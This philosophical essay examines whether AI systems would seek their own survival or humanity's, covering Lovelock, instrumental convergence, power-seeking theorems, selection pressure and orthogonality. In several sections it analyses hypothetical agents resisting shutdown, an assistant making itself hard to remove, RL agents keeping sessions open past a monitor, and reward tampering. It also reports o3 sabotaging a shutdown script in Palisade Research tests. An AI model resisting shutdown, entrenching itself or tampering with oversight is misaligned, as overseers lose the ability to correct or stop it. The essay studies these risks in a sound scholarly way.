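Lovelock puts the limit for any kind of life on Earth at an average temperature of 47°C, compared with about 15°C today. Beyond that, he thinks, "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment". He worries that hot oceans would release water vapour, which would trap heat and cause more evaporation, until Earth ended up like Venus. He doesn't mean that circuits would fail at 47°C. He thinks Earth is very unlikely to reach that temperature in the imaginable future, but suggests that heating might start to accelerate at around 30°C.

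Human bodies are much more sensitive to heat than electronics. In the 1940s, Lovelock and a colleague tested this on their own skin, and found that a copper rod at 50°C burned them within a minute. Manufacturers routinely sell chips for use in hotter surroundings than that:

| | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Earth's average today | 15°C |
| Lovelock's suggested tipping point | 30°C |
| Lovelock's limit for life | 47°C |
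| Usual upper rating for consumer chips | 70°C |
| Usual upper rating for industrial chips | 85°C |
| Usual upper rating for military chips | 125°C |
| Test of simple silicon carbide circuits under Venus-like conditions | about 460°C |

In the last of these, NASA engineers ran circuits for about three weeks in a chamber that imitated the surface of Venus. The circuits were far too simple to run an AI system, but the result suggests that machines might survive even Lovelock's worst case.

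Appleyard summarises the argument by saying that AI beings are "likely to be as vulnerable to heat as humans". This may be true if Earth were turning into another Venus, but it is false if Earth were only much hotter than it is now. At an average temperature of 35°C, much of the planet would be deadly to people, while machines could mostly keep running with more cooling.

Machines might also prefer Earth to be colder than people would like. Industrial chips typically work down to −40°C, and computers shed waste heat more easily in cold air. A machine that cared only about its hardware might accept an ice age that ruined most of the world's farmland. So even if machines need a cool planet, as Lovelock's third step claims, it doesn't directly follow that they have a reason to preserve a living one, which is his fourth.

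### The cost of preserving and the cost of replacing

Even if machines need Earth to stay cool, they might not need living things to cool it. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that cyborgs could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and that such projects would be "well within their capability". Their decision to preserve the living system would then depend on whether doing so takes fewer resources than replacing it or leaving Earth.

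In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel estimated that a cloud of small spacecraft could block 1.8% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would weigh about 20 million tonnes and cost a few trillion dollars. Blocking that much light would offset about 200 million years of the Sun's brightening, although the machines would have to keep replacing worn-out craft.

If the living system died, the machines would have to do more to keep the planet cool. On Lovelock's figures, a lifeless Earth would be at about 50°C because the Sun is 20% brighter than it was. To offset the extra sunlight, mirrors would have to block a sixth of what the Earth receives today, about nine times as much as Angel's cloud would block. This would be a gigantic project for us, but not obviously for machines thousands or millions of times more intelligent, as Lovelock predicts they will be.

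Unlike mirrors, plants and plankton repair and reproduce themselves and need no factory, and they have been at work for billions of years. But plants take up land and sunlight that the machines could use for solar power. A field of crops typically stores about 1% of the energy in the light that falls on it, while ordinary solar panels capture around 20%. The more electricity the machines needed, the more they would give up by leaving forests standing.

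Suppose that machines are deciding between the living system and mirrors. The table uses invented numbers for the costs, and assumes that a failure of the cooling would cost them 300 units:

| | Keep the living system | Mirrors, early on | Mirrors, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss from failure | 0.03 | 3 | 0.03 |
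| Total | 2.03 | 8 | 1.03 |

The machines do best to preserve the living system until they have made mirrors that are more reliable and take fewer resources. Then they do best to replace it, even though their goals have not changed and the living system works as well as ever. Even while preservation takes fewer resources for the machines as a group, each machine might leave the work to the others, a problem researchers have studied with AI agents that share a resource.

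Lovelock seems to have expected something like this. He wrote that cyborgs would need people and the rest of the organic world "initially at least". According to the blog post *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, which cites page numbers, he also raised the possibility that electronic light collectors would replace plants, leaving less oxygen in the air. In Powell's summary, AI might at first work with people to protect the planet but later remake it in ways that suit synthetic life and are "quite possibly deadly for us".

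The other option is to leave Earth. Lovelock scorned the idea of settling Mars, and told BBC Science Focus that nowhere else in the Solar System would be better than Earth. But his objections are mostly about what Mars would do to people. He thought Antarctica would be more hospitable because at least its air is breathable, which makes no difference to a machine. Rovers have already worked on Mars for years. Machines would still need factories there to make spare parts, and building those might take more resources than staying on Earth for a very long time. Even so, leaving would probably be easier for them than for us.

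### Needing plants without needing people

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from machines needing a living planet to machines needing humans. Photosynthesis feeds nearly everything on Earth and removes carbon dioxide from the air, while microbes break down dead matter and return nutrients to the soil. Humans do neither, and because our species is only about 300,000 years old, life survived without us for more than 99.99% of its history. Crist writes that it is "not at all clear that humans are necessary" for controlling the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia or because they have a sense of humour.

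Lovelock had offered an answer to this before Crist's review. He told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute more on the "intelligence level" than on the metabolic one. People, unlike plants, can notice that the planet is overheating and do something about it. But Lovelock expected cyborgs to do this better than we do. If they think thousands of times faster than people and understand the climate better, they will have little need for our advice.

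A better reply on Lovelock's behalf would be that the machines should be careful, because they might not know which parts of the living system they could safely lose, and keeping people might take very little effort. This is a good reason not to wipe out an obscure soil microbe, but a weaker reason to keep humans, because the living system worked without us for so long and we are the part of it that is currently heating the planet. Caution also would not require keeping eight billion people, since a few thousand might be enough.

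Lovelock also thought that cyborgs might like us. He compared humans to the plants at Kew Gardens in London, which people visit for pleasure even though plants live much more slowly than they do, and he suggested that cyborg scientists might "exhibit collections of live humans". This reason is separate from his argument that cyborgs would need living things to keep the planet cool. If cyborgs kept humans for pleasure, our survival would depend on their tastes.

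Kew also shows how limited survival in a garden can be. It grows Wood's cycad, a palm-like tree that botanists have found only once in the wild, a single male in South Africa in 1895. Kew and other gardens have grown copies from its offshoots, but nobody has found a female for it to breed with, and the species is extinct in the wild. A few thousand people living in a well-run enclosure would count as human survival, but few people who want humanity to survive have that in mind.

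Reviewers have disagreed about how much Lovelock promised. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* says that AI systems may save humankind as well as themselves, though perhaps as "pets and play-things". Crist insists that Lovelock was not predicting the survival of human civilisation and took its collapse for granted. Crist's reading fits the book's reasoning better, because Lovelock's argument at most gives machines a reason to want the planet to survive for as long as preserving it is the easiest way to protect themselves.

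### Dependence on people today

Today's AI systems do need people, for reasons unrelated to the Sun. People run the power stations and repair the cables. A data centre that lost its grid connection could typically run on its own diesel generators for a few days before somebody had to deliver more fuel. People also make the chips, through a supply chain so specialised that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones.

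Chips also break. When Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and most of these faults were in the hardware. Software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, but it could not replace a broken chip.

This gives a machine that wants to keep running a far more urgent reason to preserve people than the one Lovelock gave. Without them it would stop within days, or within years if it had its own power supply but no spare parts. It probably needs many people, because chip engineers need farmers, doctors and teachers. But this dependence will shrink if robots learn to do more of their work, and it could end long before the Sun is noticeably brighter. Machines may need people for decades and a living planet for much longer, but neither need gives them a lasting reason to want humanity to survive.

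### Degroot on alignment in both directions

If machines stop needing people, peace between humans and machines will have to depend on something else. In the essay *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2026) suggests that it might depend partly on how people treat machines. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Degroot accepts that this is important, and worries that a powerful machine with other goals could take away our control of the future or even exterminate us. But he thinks humanity should also align itself with the needs of machines, and asks what we owe to our "potential synthetic descendants".

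He argues that machines are becoming so capable that the way people exploit them disturbingly echoes imperialism and colonialism. In his view, alignment should help machines understand what they are, or perhaps who they are, rather than enslave them. He does not claim to know that machines can think. He points out that researchers have found patterns inside language models that seem to correspond to particular concepts, which may mean that the models represent the world internally. But he thinks the echoes of imperialism and colonialism should change how we approach alignment even if machines never think as people do.

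Degroot and Lovelock both describe intelligent machines as our descendants and hope that we can share a world with them. An advantage of Degroot's proposal is that it doesn't require people to be useful to machines, but machines may not return the good treatment we give them. People often treat each other fairly partly because each side can retaliate or expects to need the other again. We might be unable to retaliate against a machine much more powerful than us, and it might not expect to need us. It might still treat us well if it valued fairness for its own sake, but that would depend on how its developers had trained it.

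The comparison with colonialism is also flawed because colonised peoples had their own needs and aims before anyone conquered them, whereas developers help create an AI system's needs. *The message hidden within the pattern*, a philosophical paper on what it calls the "reverse alignment problem", likewise argues that alignment works in both directions between human values and the machines people use. If so, people have to decide which needs machines should have, as well as find out what machines need and adapt to it. A developer could build a machine that needs very little from us or one that cares a great deal about what happens to us.

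## Arguments that machines would seek their own survival

Lovelock expected evolution to produce machines that want to survive. Other writers think a machine would want to survive even if it had never evolved, because it could not do its job if someone switched it off. An objection to one of these arguments often does not apply to the other.

### The instrumental argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include protecting themselves from harm, acquiring resources and using resources efficiently. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence builds on this. Besides survival and resources, his list of goals that agents would tend to adopt includes keeping their final goals unchanged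 and improving their minds and technology.

The argument doesn't assume that the machine fears death. The machine only has to compare what will happen if it keeps running with what will happen if it stops, and prefer whichever serves its goal better. We can do this for three agents. The first wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. The second serves human welfare by helping to save lives in a hospital. The third wants to be off from noon onwards, and it is now nine in the morning. The figures are invented:

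| | If it keeps running | If it stops now | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker, no replacement | 10 million paperclips | None | +10 million paperclips |
| Paperclip maker, better replacement | 10 million paperclips | 12 million paperclips | −2 million paperclips |
| Hospital agent, no replacement | 1,000 lives saved | 900 lives saved | +100 lives |
| Hospital agent, better replacement | 1,000 lives saved | 1,100 lives saved | −100 lives |
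| Noon agent, nobody would restart it | 99% chance of being off | 100% chance of being off | −1 percentage point |
| Noon agent, somebody might restart it | 99% chance of being off | 80% chance of being off | +19 percentage points |

If nobody would replace the paperclip maker, a 10% risk of a fatal power cut reduces its expected output by a million paperclips. It would therefore give up any smaller number of paperclips to remove the risk. The hospital agent would sacrifice at most ten lives for the same protection, because the doctors would save most of the patients without the agent. It would not, for example, buy a backup battery with money that could save 20 patients.

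Both agents would prefer to stop if a better machine were ready to take over. The noon agent would normally prefer to stop at once, since its off switch might fail later. But if a technician might restart it in the afternoon, it has a reason to stay on for three more hours and disable its starter. An agent whose only goal is to be off could therefore resist being switched off, so we can infer little about a machine's ultimate goals from its resistance.

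Whether an AI serves its goal by continuing to run depends on what would happen if it stopped. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would, but then we have to specify the alternative. The paperclip maker promotes its goal by running if the factory would otherwise be empty, but hinders it if a faster machine would take its place.

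### Turner's theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) used mathematics to study what most agents would do, which three invented agents can't show. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, like a piece on a board. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of moving that earns the highest total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

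Suppose the agent comes to a fork. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can choose one of three rooms and stay there. We give these four outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 points in random order. Going right is optimal whenever one of the rooms is worth 3 points, which happens in 75% of cases. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal in 99% of cases.

The theorem generalises this to any fork where the options on one side include a copy of everything on the other side, plus others. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the outcomes, at least half of the resulting functions will favour the side with more options, apart from ties. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with fewer options, so optimal policies for most reward functions avoid it.

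This result assumes that the agent knows exactly how its world works and always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. An impatient agent might take a small immediate reward even if shutdown followed.

The result also depends on how we count outcomes. The fork treats being switched off as a single outcome, but the paperclip maker would value it very differently depending on what replaced it. If an agent could choose among four possible successors before it was switched off, the left branch would have four outcomes and the right would have three, and the best outcome would be on the left 57% of the time.

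Above all, "most reward functions" refers to functions we get by shuffling rewards, and no developer chooses rewards that way. Rewards also shape a system's habits during training without necessarily becoming its goal, as Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay. The theorem is strong evidence that many possible goals favour survival, but much weaker evidence about the goals of a particular machine.

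### Gallow's objection

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent with random desires, but is more sceptical. He thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that certain things, such as resources or technology, would be useful for a superintelligent agent to have with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list, but argues that the second doesn't follow from it. A billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

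Gallow then asks which choices we should expect from an agent if we know nothing about its desires. If it has four options, does any of them have a better than one-in-four chance of being the one it prefers? He finds three biases of this kind:

- The agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If you can have tea, have coffee or toss a coin between them, tossing the coin is never better than taking the drink you prefer.
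- It is more likely to choose options that preserve its present desires.
- It is more likely to choose options that give it more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The third bias he does find, towards having more choices, resembles Turner's result, but he argues that this isn't the same as having power in any ordinary sense. A bigger menu can even be a burden, since it takes longer to read and might make other people resentful.

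To see how these biases interact, suppose that if the agent goes right, somebody else now picks its room at random. Going right is then worth the average of the three rooms, which is better than being switched off only if "off" is worth 0 or 1 point, rather than 2 or 3. The agent therefore prefers to go right in half of cases, instead of three quarters.

In the original fork, survival was attractive because the agent would control what happened next. A real agent would usually have only partial control, so it might be able to choose the second or third room, but an accident could put it in the first. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow said that plans that involve seeking power are more likely because there are more of them, but less likely because they are unpredictable, and that he had "no idea" which effect would be larger in that case. But if survival is attractive because of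 control, the argument for it should become stronger as machines become more capable.

Even the bias towards preserving desires is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal no longer has that goal to fail at pursuing. This matters for survival if a machine's survival means the survival of its goals rather than of a particular computer.

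Gallow concludes that these biases are at best weak evidence that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. He assumes only for the sake of argument that its desires would be random, and he thinks it fair to suspect that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task. This suspicion strengthens the case that machines would seek their own survival. Most jobs that people would pay a machine to do are ongoing, and a machine that wanted to do such a job well would usually have some reason to keep running, though a limited one like the hospital agent's.

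### The selection argument

Selection could also make persistent machines common, even if no machine ever thought about its own future. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI. Natural selection requires variation, some inheritance between generations, and differences in how well variants spread. AI development has all three, because developers make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that do badly.

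In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) restate the argument and warn that selection often favours selfish traits. They call a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans, whatever the system intends. One of their examples is an AI system that helps people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if the system was trying to be helpful.

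Small differences in persistence can have large effects. Suppose that companies are running a million copies of each of two variants. In every period they keep 99% of the copies of the first and 95% of the copies of the second:

| | Start | After 10 periods | After 50 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at 99% | 1,000,000 | 904,000 | 605,000 | 366,000 |
| Kept at 95% | 1,000,000 | 599,000 | 76,900 | 5,900 |
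| Ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 62 |

After 100 periods, the first variant is about 62 times as common as the second, because (0.99 ÷ 0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62. It started with half of the copies and now makes up more than 98% of those that remain.

The gap would be much smaller if companies kept buying new copies of both. If they added the same number of each in every period, the ratio would eventually level off at five to one, because the first variant loses 1% of its copies per period and the second loses 5%. The ratio grows without limit only if neither variant receives new copies or if new copies come from the surviving ones, as when organisms reproduce.

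This calculation doesn't depend on what either variant wants. The first might be cheaper to run or crash less often. Banks still run programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because replacing them is expensive and risky. No one thinks these programs were trying to survive, though they have outlasted many of their rivals.

Selection can favour AI systems with a goal of persisting if that goal makes people more likely to keep them. An assistant that wanted to continue might make itself difficult to remove, for example by storing a company's records in a format that only it could read. The company might then keep it longer than a better assistant whose records were easy to transfer. For selection to have this effect, the goal must arise, pass to later versions, and help an assistant survive more than it hurts. If companies noticed the tactic and deleted every assistant that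 tried it, selection would work against the goal.

### Who does the selecting

The traits that selection favors therefore depend on who decides which systems continue. Users tend to keep systems they find useful or pleasant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they missed it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The model came back because people liked it, which didn't require it to have any goals of its own.

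A company also considers costs, legal risks and what it hopes to sell next. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in early 2026, although some users were still attached to it. A company might prefer a system that is easy to shut down, because such a system is cheaper to update and less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Farmers have similarly bred cattle to be docile. The world has about a billion cattle because they are useful to people, but the individual animals do not live long.

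Selection would work more as it does in the wild if machines copied themselves and the copies competed for computers and electricity. Traits that helped a machine make more copies would then spread, whether or not people benefited. A tendency to avoid deletion would be an obvious advantage. This gives people a reason to keep control over copying, even if they think today's systems have no wish to survive.

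### Heylighen on living things and language models

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel agrees that natural selection makes organisms selfish, but he thinks this is why we should not expect language models to be selfish. He offers two main arguments, one about the origin of goals and one about the limits of planning.

He begins with *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, using food and energy from its surroundings, and dies if it stops. Natural selection eliminated organisms that did too little to keep this process going, and gave the descendants of the others an inner drive to survive, grow and reproduce.

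An animal that dies of a poison cannot learn to avoid it. Evolution has therefore equipped animals with what Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls "vicarious selectors", which reject bad actions before natural selection eliminates the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Over billions of years, organisms accumulated many of these mechanisms, from cell membranes that keep out toxins to human feelings and social norms. Heylighen thinks our values come from this untidy collection, which has never been combined into a single score.

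A language model produces text for people, does not make or repair itself, and gets its goals from its users' prompts. Data centre staff maintain its electricity and cooling, and if these failed, the model would stop without trying to restore them. People also choose technology that is useful to them, which tends to produce systems that please their users, sometimes to the point of flattery. Heylighen therefore says that language models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". He sees no reason why they would want to survive, dominate people or compete with them for resources.

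Heylighen's second argument is against instrumental convergence. He thinks that even a machine given a single rigid goal could not use it to plan in the real world, because there are too many possibilities to evaluate. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model choosing each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Heylighen connects this with the "frame problem", the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences are relevant to a decision.

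Organisms manage because their many values direct their attention to what matters, while language models rely on having learned from human writing which continuations are plausible. Heylighen argues that the models also absorb ordinary human values in the process, so he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a sensible next step.

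A machine with one overriding goal would have no such help. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, software bugs and every living person, as well as how its solutions might interfere with each other. Replacing wooden parts with metal ones to stop termites, for instance, would increase the risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that the machine could never finish planning, and that scenarios in which it exterminates humanity are astronomically implausible.

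He makes an exception for AI agents that people allow to copy themselves. If selection favoured those best at growing and reproducing independently, the agents could evolve values of their own that conflict with ours. They might compete with people for electricity, for example. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to copy themselves.

### Weighing Heylighen's case

The argument from self-production is a good reason to doubt that today's language models have survival as a final goal, as animals do. But Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that a machine needs such a drive to protect itself. The paperclip maker has no metabolism and feels no fear. It protects itself because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped running, and its goal could have come entirely from its user.

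Heylighen needs his second argument to rule this out, and his own chess example counts against that argument. Nobody can examine 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, but computers whose only goal is to win have played better chess than any human for many years. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, learning what was relevant to winning without absorbing any human values. It learned to estimate which positions were promising and examined only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

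Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules while the world does not. This does make planning in the world much harder, but the difficulty comes from the world's openness and also affects agents with many goals. A machine also doesn't have to list every obstacle before it can deal with one, and a labeled off switch would be one of the easier obstacles to notice. People look both ways before they cross the road, even though they can't list everything that might kill them.

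If language models learn human values from text, as Heylighen claims, they presumably also learn how much people value staying alive. He says that the texts models learn from are highly unlikely to contain criminal plans, but crime novels are full of them, and plenty of science fiction describes computers that refuse to let anyone turn them off. A plausible continuation of "The robot learned that they would shut it down at midnight, so it…" is that it tried to prevent the shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a system with superhuman abilities would be dangerous even if it had only ordinary human instincts for self-preservation, which it might acquire by imitating people.

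### Agents trained on long tasks

Heylighen is mostly thinking of a chatbot that answers a prompt and then does nothing until the next one. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train agents on long tasks. For instance, an agent might repair a large program over hundreds of steps and receive a reward only if the program then passes its tests.

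Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. If he is right, it could select for behavior that keeps an agent running, even if nobody rewards survival itself. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of the tasks it is able to finish, and a monitoring program tries to close the session early in 5% of runs. If the agent allows this and gets no reward for those runs, it succeeds 57% of the time overall. If it finds a way to keep the session open, it succeeds 60% of the time. Training will then tend to strengthen whatever kept the session open.

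This pressure to keep running comes from how people design training, so it can be weak or absent. Developers can remove it by leaving interrupted runs out of the calculation, in which case both kinds of agent score 60%. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be made safe to interrupt in roughly this sense, so that being interrupted does not teach the agent to avoid or seek interruption.

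There is some evidence that agents behave as this example suggests. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could continue. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in their version of the test when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. That result fits a wish to finish the task better than a wish to live. But Palisade's test still shows that an agent without a metabolism can act to keep itself running, which Heylighen's account gives little reason to expect.

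An agent that only wanted to finish its task would, like the sand counter, lose interest in continuing once it was done. That is reassuring for a task like fixing a bug, but less so for running a company or defending a network, which have no natural end. An agent that cared about reward itself might have even more reason to continue. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if an agent can take control of its reward mechanism, it maximises its reward by doing so and then preserving itself. It would need to keep the rewards coming, so anyone who might stop them would be a threat. However, Turner's essay suggests that training with rewards may not produce an agent that cares about reward.

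Heylighen's account therefore fits a chatbot better than an agent that has to keep working for days. Such an agent still gets its goals from people and does not produce its own parts, but it can learn to protect the process it needs for its task. Researchers can also make an agent's existence precarious on purpose, as in the Sugarscape experiment, a simulation in which agents die if they run out of energy.

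### Whether machines' goals must conflict with ours

A machine that sought to survive might be harmless if it could do so without interfering with people. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that it would stay harmless. They consider four ways humanity might survive AI: scientific barriers prevent very powerful systems, people ban them, the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable those that would. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives.

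The third possibility is the one that concerns machines' goals. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems wouldn't need to love us. It would be enough if they were indifferent, for example because they only wanted to study obscure mathematics or explore space. But they give four reasons to expect trouble:

- Companies will want AI workers that promote their own success, and companies are already in conflict with each other.
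- Machines will need scarce resources and may resist human control, whatever their final goals are.
- If indifferent machines flew off into space, AI companies would go back to work and build others that they could use.
- Present methods for shaping a model's goals, such as having people rate its answers, do not inspire confidence.

In *Defending Alignment*, a published reply, Rory Svarc argues that none of these reasons seriously challenges the hope that machines' goals will keep them from destroying us. Conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Nation-states also promote the welfare of some people over others and often come into conflict, but this alone is not a strong reason to think powerful states will destroy humanity. We would want to know how conflict would lead to destruction, and Svarc thinks Cappelen and colleagues do not explain this.

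Instrumental convergence does not imply that machines would threaten humanity. Svarc observes that a father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always pursue more. Machines would threaten humanity only if, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power were their best option even when it destroyed us. A complex mind might also want to avoid violence, follow certain rules or defer to people.

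Whether a machine would fight humans for resources depends heavily on how much it gains from having more. Suppose it can either share Earth's resources equally with humans or fight for all of them, with a 5% chance of losing everything. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, sharing is worth 0.5 to it and fighting is worth 0.95, so it fights. If half of the resources would give it 99% of what it wants, sharing is worth 0.99, so it shares. The paperclip maker is like the first machine, and the father is like the second. Both have an instrumental reason to survive, so we can't tell from that reason alone which of them a real machine would resemble.

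Svarc replies to the selection argument that companies have far stronger incentives to avoid building machines that want to destroy humanity than to avoid building indifferent ones. This is true of companies that can tell the difference, but Cappelen and colleagues could answer that a dangerous machine might look useful until it was too late, and that a company racing its competitors might not check very carefully. Svarc's comparison with states is also less reassuring than it sounds. States consist of people and need soldiers and taxpayers, which gives them a reason for restraint that a machine able to manage without people would lack.

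Svarc shows that conflict between machines and humans need not be fatal, but he does not claim to show that it won't be. He accepts that his suggestions about the motives of future machines are speculative. The dispute leaves open whether machines and humans could both satisfy a wish to survive, as hikers can all get home, or would be rivals, like two kings who both want Milan.

### From self-survival to human or planetary survival

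The instrumental argument implies that many machines would have a reason to continue while this serves their goals, and the selection argument gives some reason to expect machines that persist. Any survival goal that results would only be a same-type goal, because it would be for the machine itself, its successors or its project to continue. Neither argument is enough to show that machines would share the goal of human survival.

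An AI system's final goal might include humanity's future. The hospital agent's goal comes close, and the agent would even accept its own replacement to save more people. But saving lives isn't quite the same as preserving humanity. If the agent wanted as few deaths as possible, it might welcome a world in which nobody had children, since fewer births would eventually mean fewer deaths. Its developers would have to give it a goal that covers future generations, and training would have to instil that goal rather than a similar one.

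Alternatively, a machine might need people, as today's systems do. It would protect them for that reason only if it recognized this and planned far enough ahead. Even then, the paperclip maker might protect only the engineers who repair it.

Selection could favour machines that protect humanity if people kept control of the selection process and consistently chose such machines. Customers now mostly choose systems for their immediate benefits. They would have to prefer a system that reduced the risk of human extinction in 200 years to one that was slightly cheaper, and be able to tell which was which.

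To seek the survival of life on Earth, a machine would have to value living things for their own sake or need them in the way that Lovelock expected. A machine that wanted humanity to survive would also have a reason to protect Earth's living systems for as long as people needed them for food and air.

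## Whether reasoning would lead different minds to the same final goal

If a person and a machine each want their own survival, they have the same type of goal but not a shared one. They might still come to share a goal if careful reasoning led both to it. Just as mathematicians in different countries discover the same prime numbers, perhaps any mind that thought hard enough about what matters would conclude that humanity should continue. People who disagree with each other now might also come to agree if they knew more and had longer to think.

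### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument against this hope is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. It holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Everitt, Lea and Hutter use a similar definition in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition includes choosing worthwhile goals, so Everitt and colleagues reject the belief that a machine calculating decimals of pi would eventually realise that this is dull and take up art.

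Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so Heylighen could be right that language models absorb ordinary values from human writing even if the thesis is true.

The thesis draws support from David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that there is water in the kitchen gets you out of your chair only if you are thirsty. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without its goals changing. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Such a preference may be monstrous, but on his view it is not an error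 of reasoning.

An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) adds that artificial minds could differ from each other far more than human minds do. They might develop from programs written to fight wars, prove theorems or comfort the lonely, and it would be surprising if they all ended up wanting the same things.

Even among people, intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, and nearly all of them scored above average. A defender of moral convergence can reply that these men were clever but had hardly reflected with an open mind. This is fair, but it makes convergence a claim about ideal reasoning, which nobody has observed.

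### The case for moral convergence

Immanuel Kant thought reason does more than find means to our ends. Suppose someone borrows money and promises to repay it, but does not intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would no longer work. Kant concluded that the borrower could not will everyone to follow the principle he is acting on, and that this makes the act wrong whatever the borrower wants. Kant also held that a perfectly rational being would always do what is right. Nothing in this argument depends on being human, so it should apply equally to a machine that can reason.

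Many philosophers who don't accept Kant's theory are still moral realists: they think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), proposed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

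If there are moral truths to discover, a machine that surpassed us in science and mathematics would presumably be good at discovering them. Moral philosophy uses many of the same skills, such as noticing contradictions and seeing what follows from a principle, so a machine that could master quantum physics could probably also follow an argument about slavery.

Bostrom answers by separating intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. He borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight headache on a Wednesday, though he hates the agony when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that judgment, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for instance at scheduling his dental work for Tuesdays.

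As a realist might point out, a sufficiently intelligent version of this man would probably notice that his attitude is arbitrary, since pain hurts just as much on Tuesdays. But noticing this would change his attitude only if he also wanted his attitudes to be justified. Similarly, parents know that their own children are not objectively more important than other people's, but knowing this doesn't make them love their children less.

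### Knowing what is right and acting on it

A machine would have to take two steps to become moral by reasoning: it would have to learn moral truths, and they would have to move it to act. Hume denied that beliefs could do this without a desire. But even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, Bostrom thinks that the orthogonality thesis could still hold, because a highly intelligent agent might

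- have other desires that are strong enough to override the moral belief,
- never acquire the moral belief, or
- have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs or desires.

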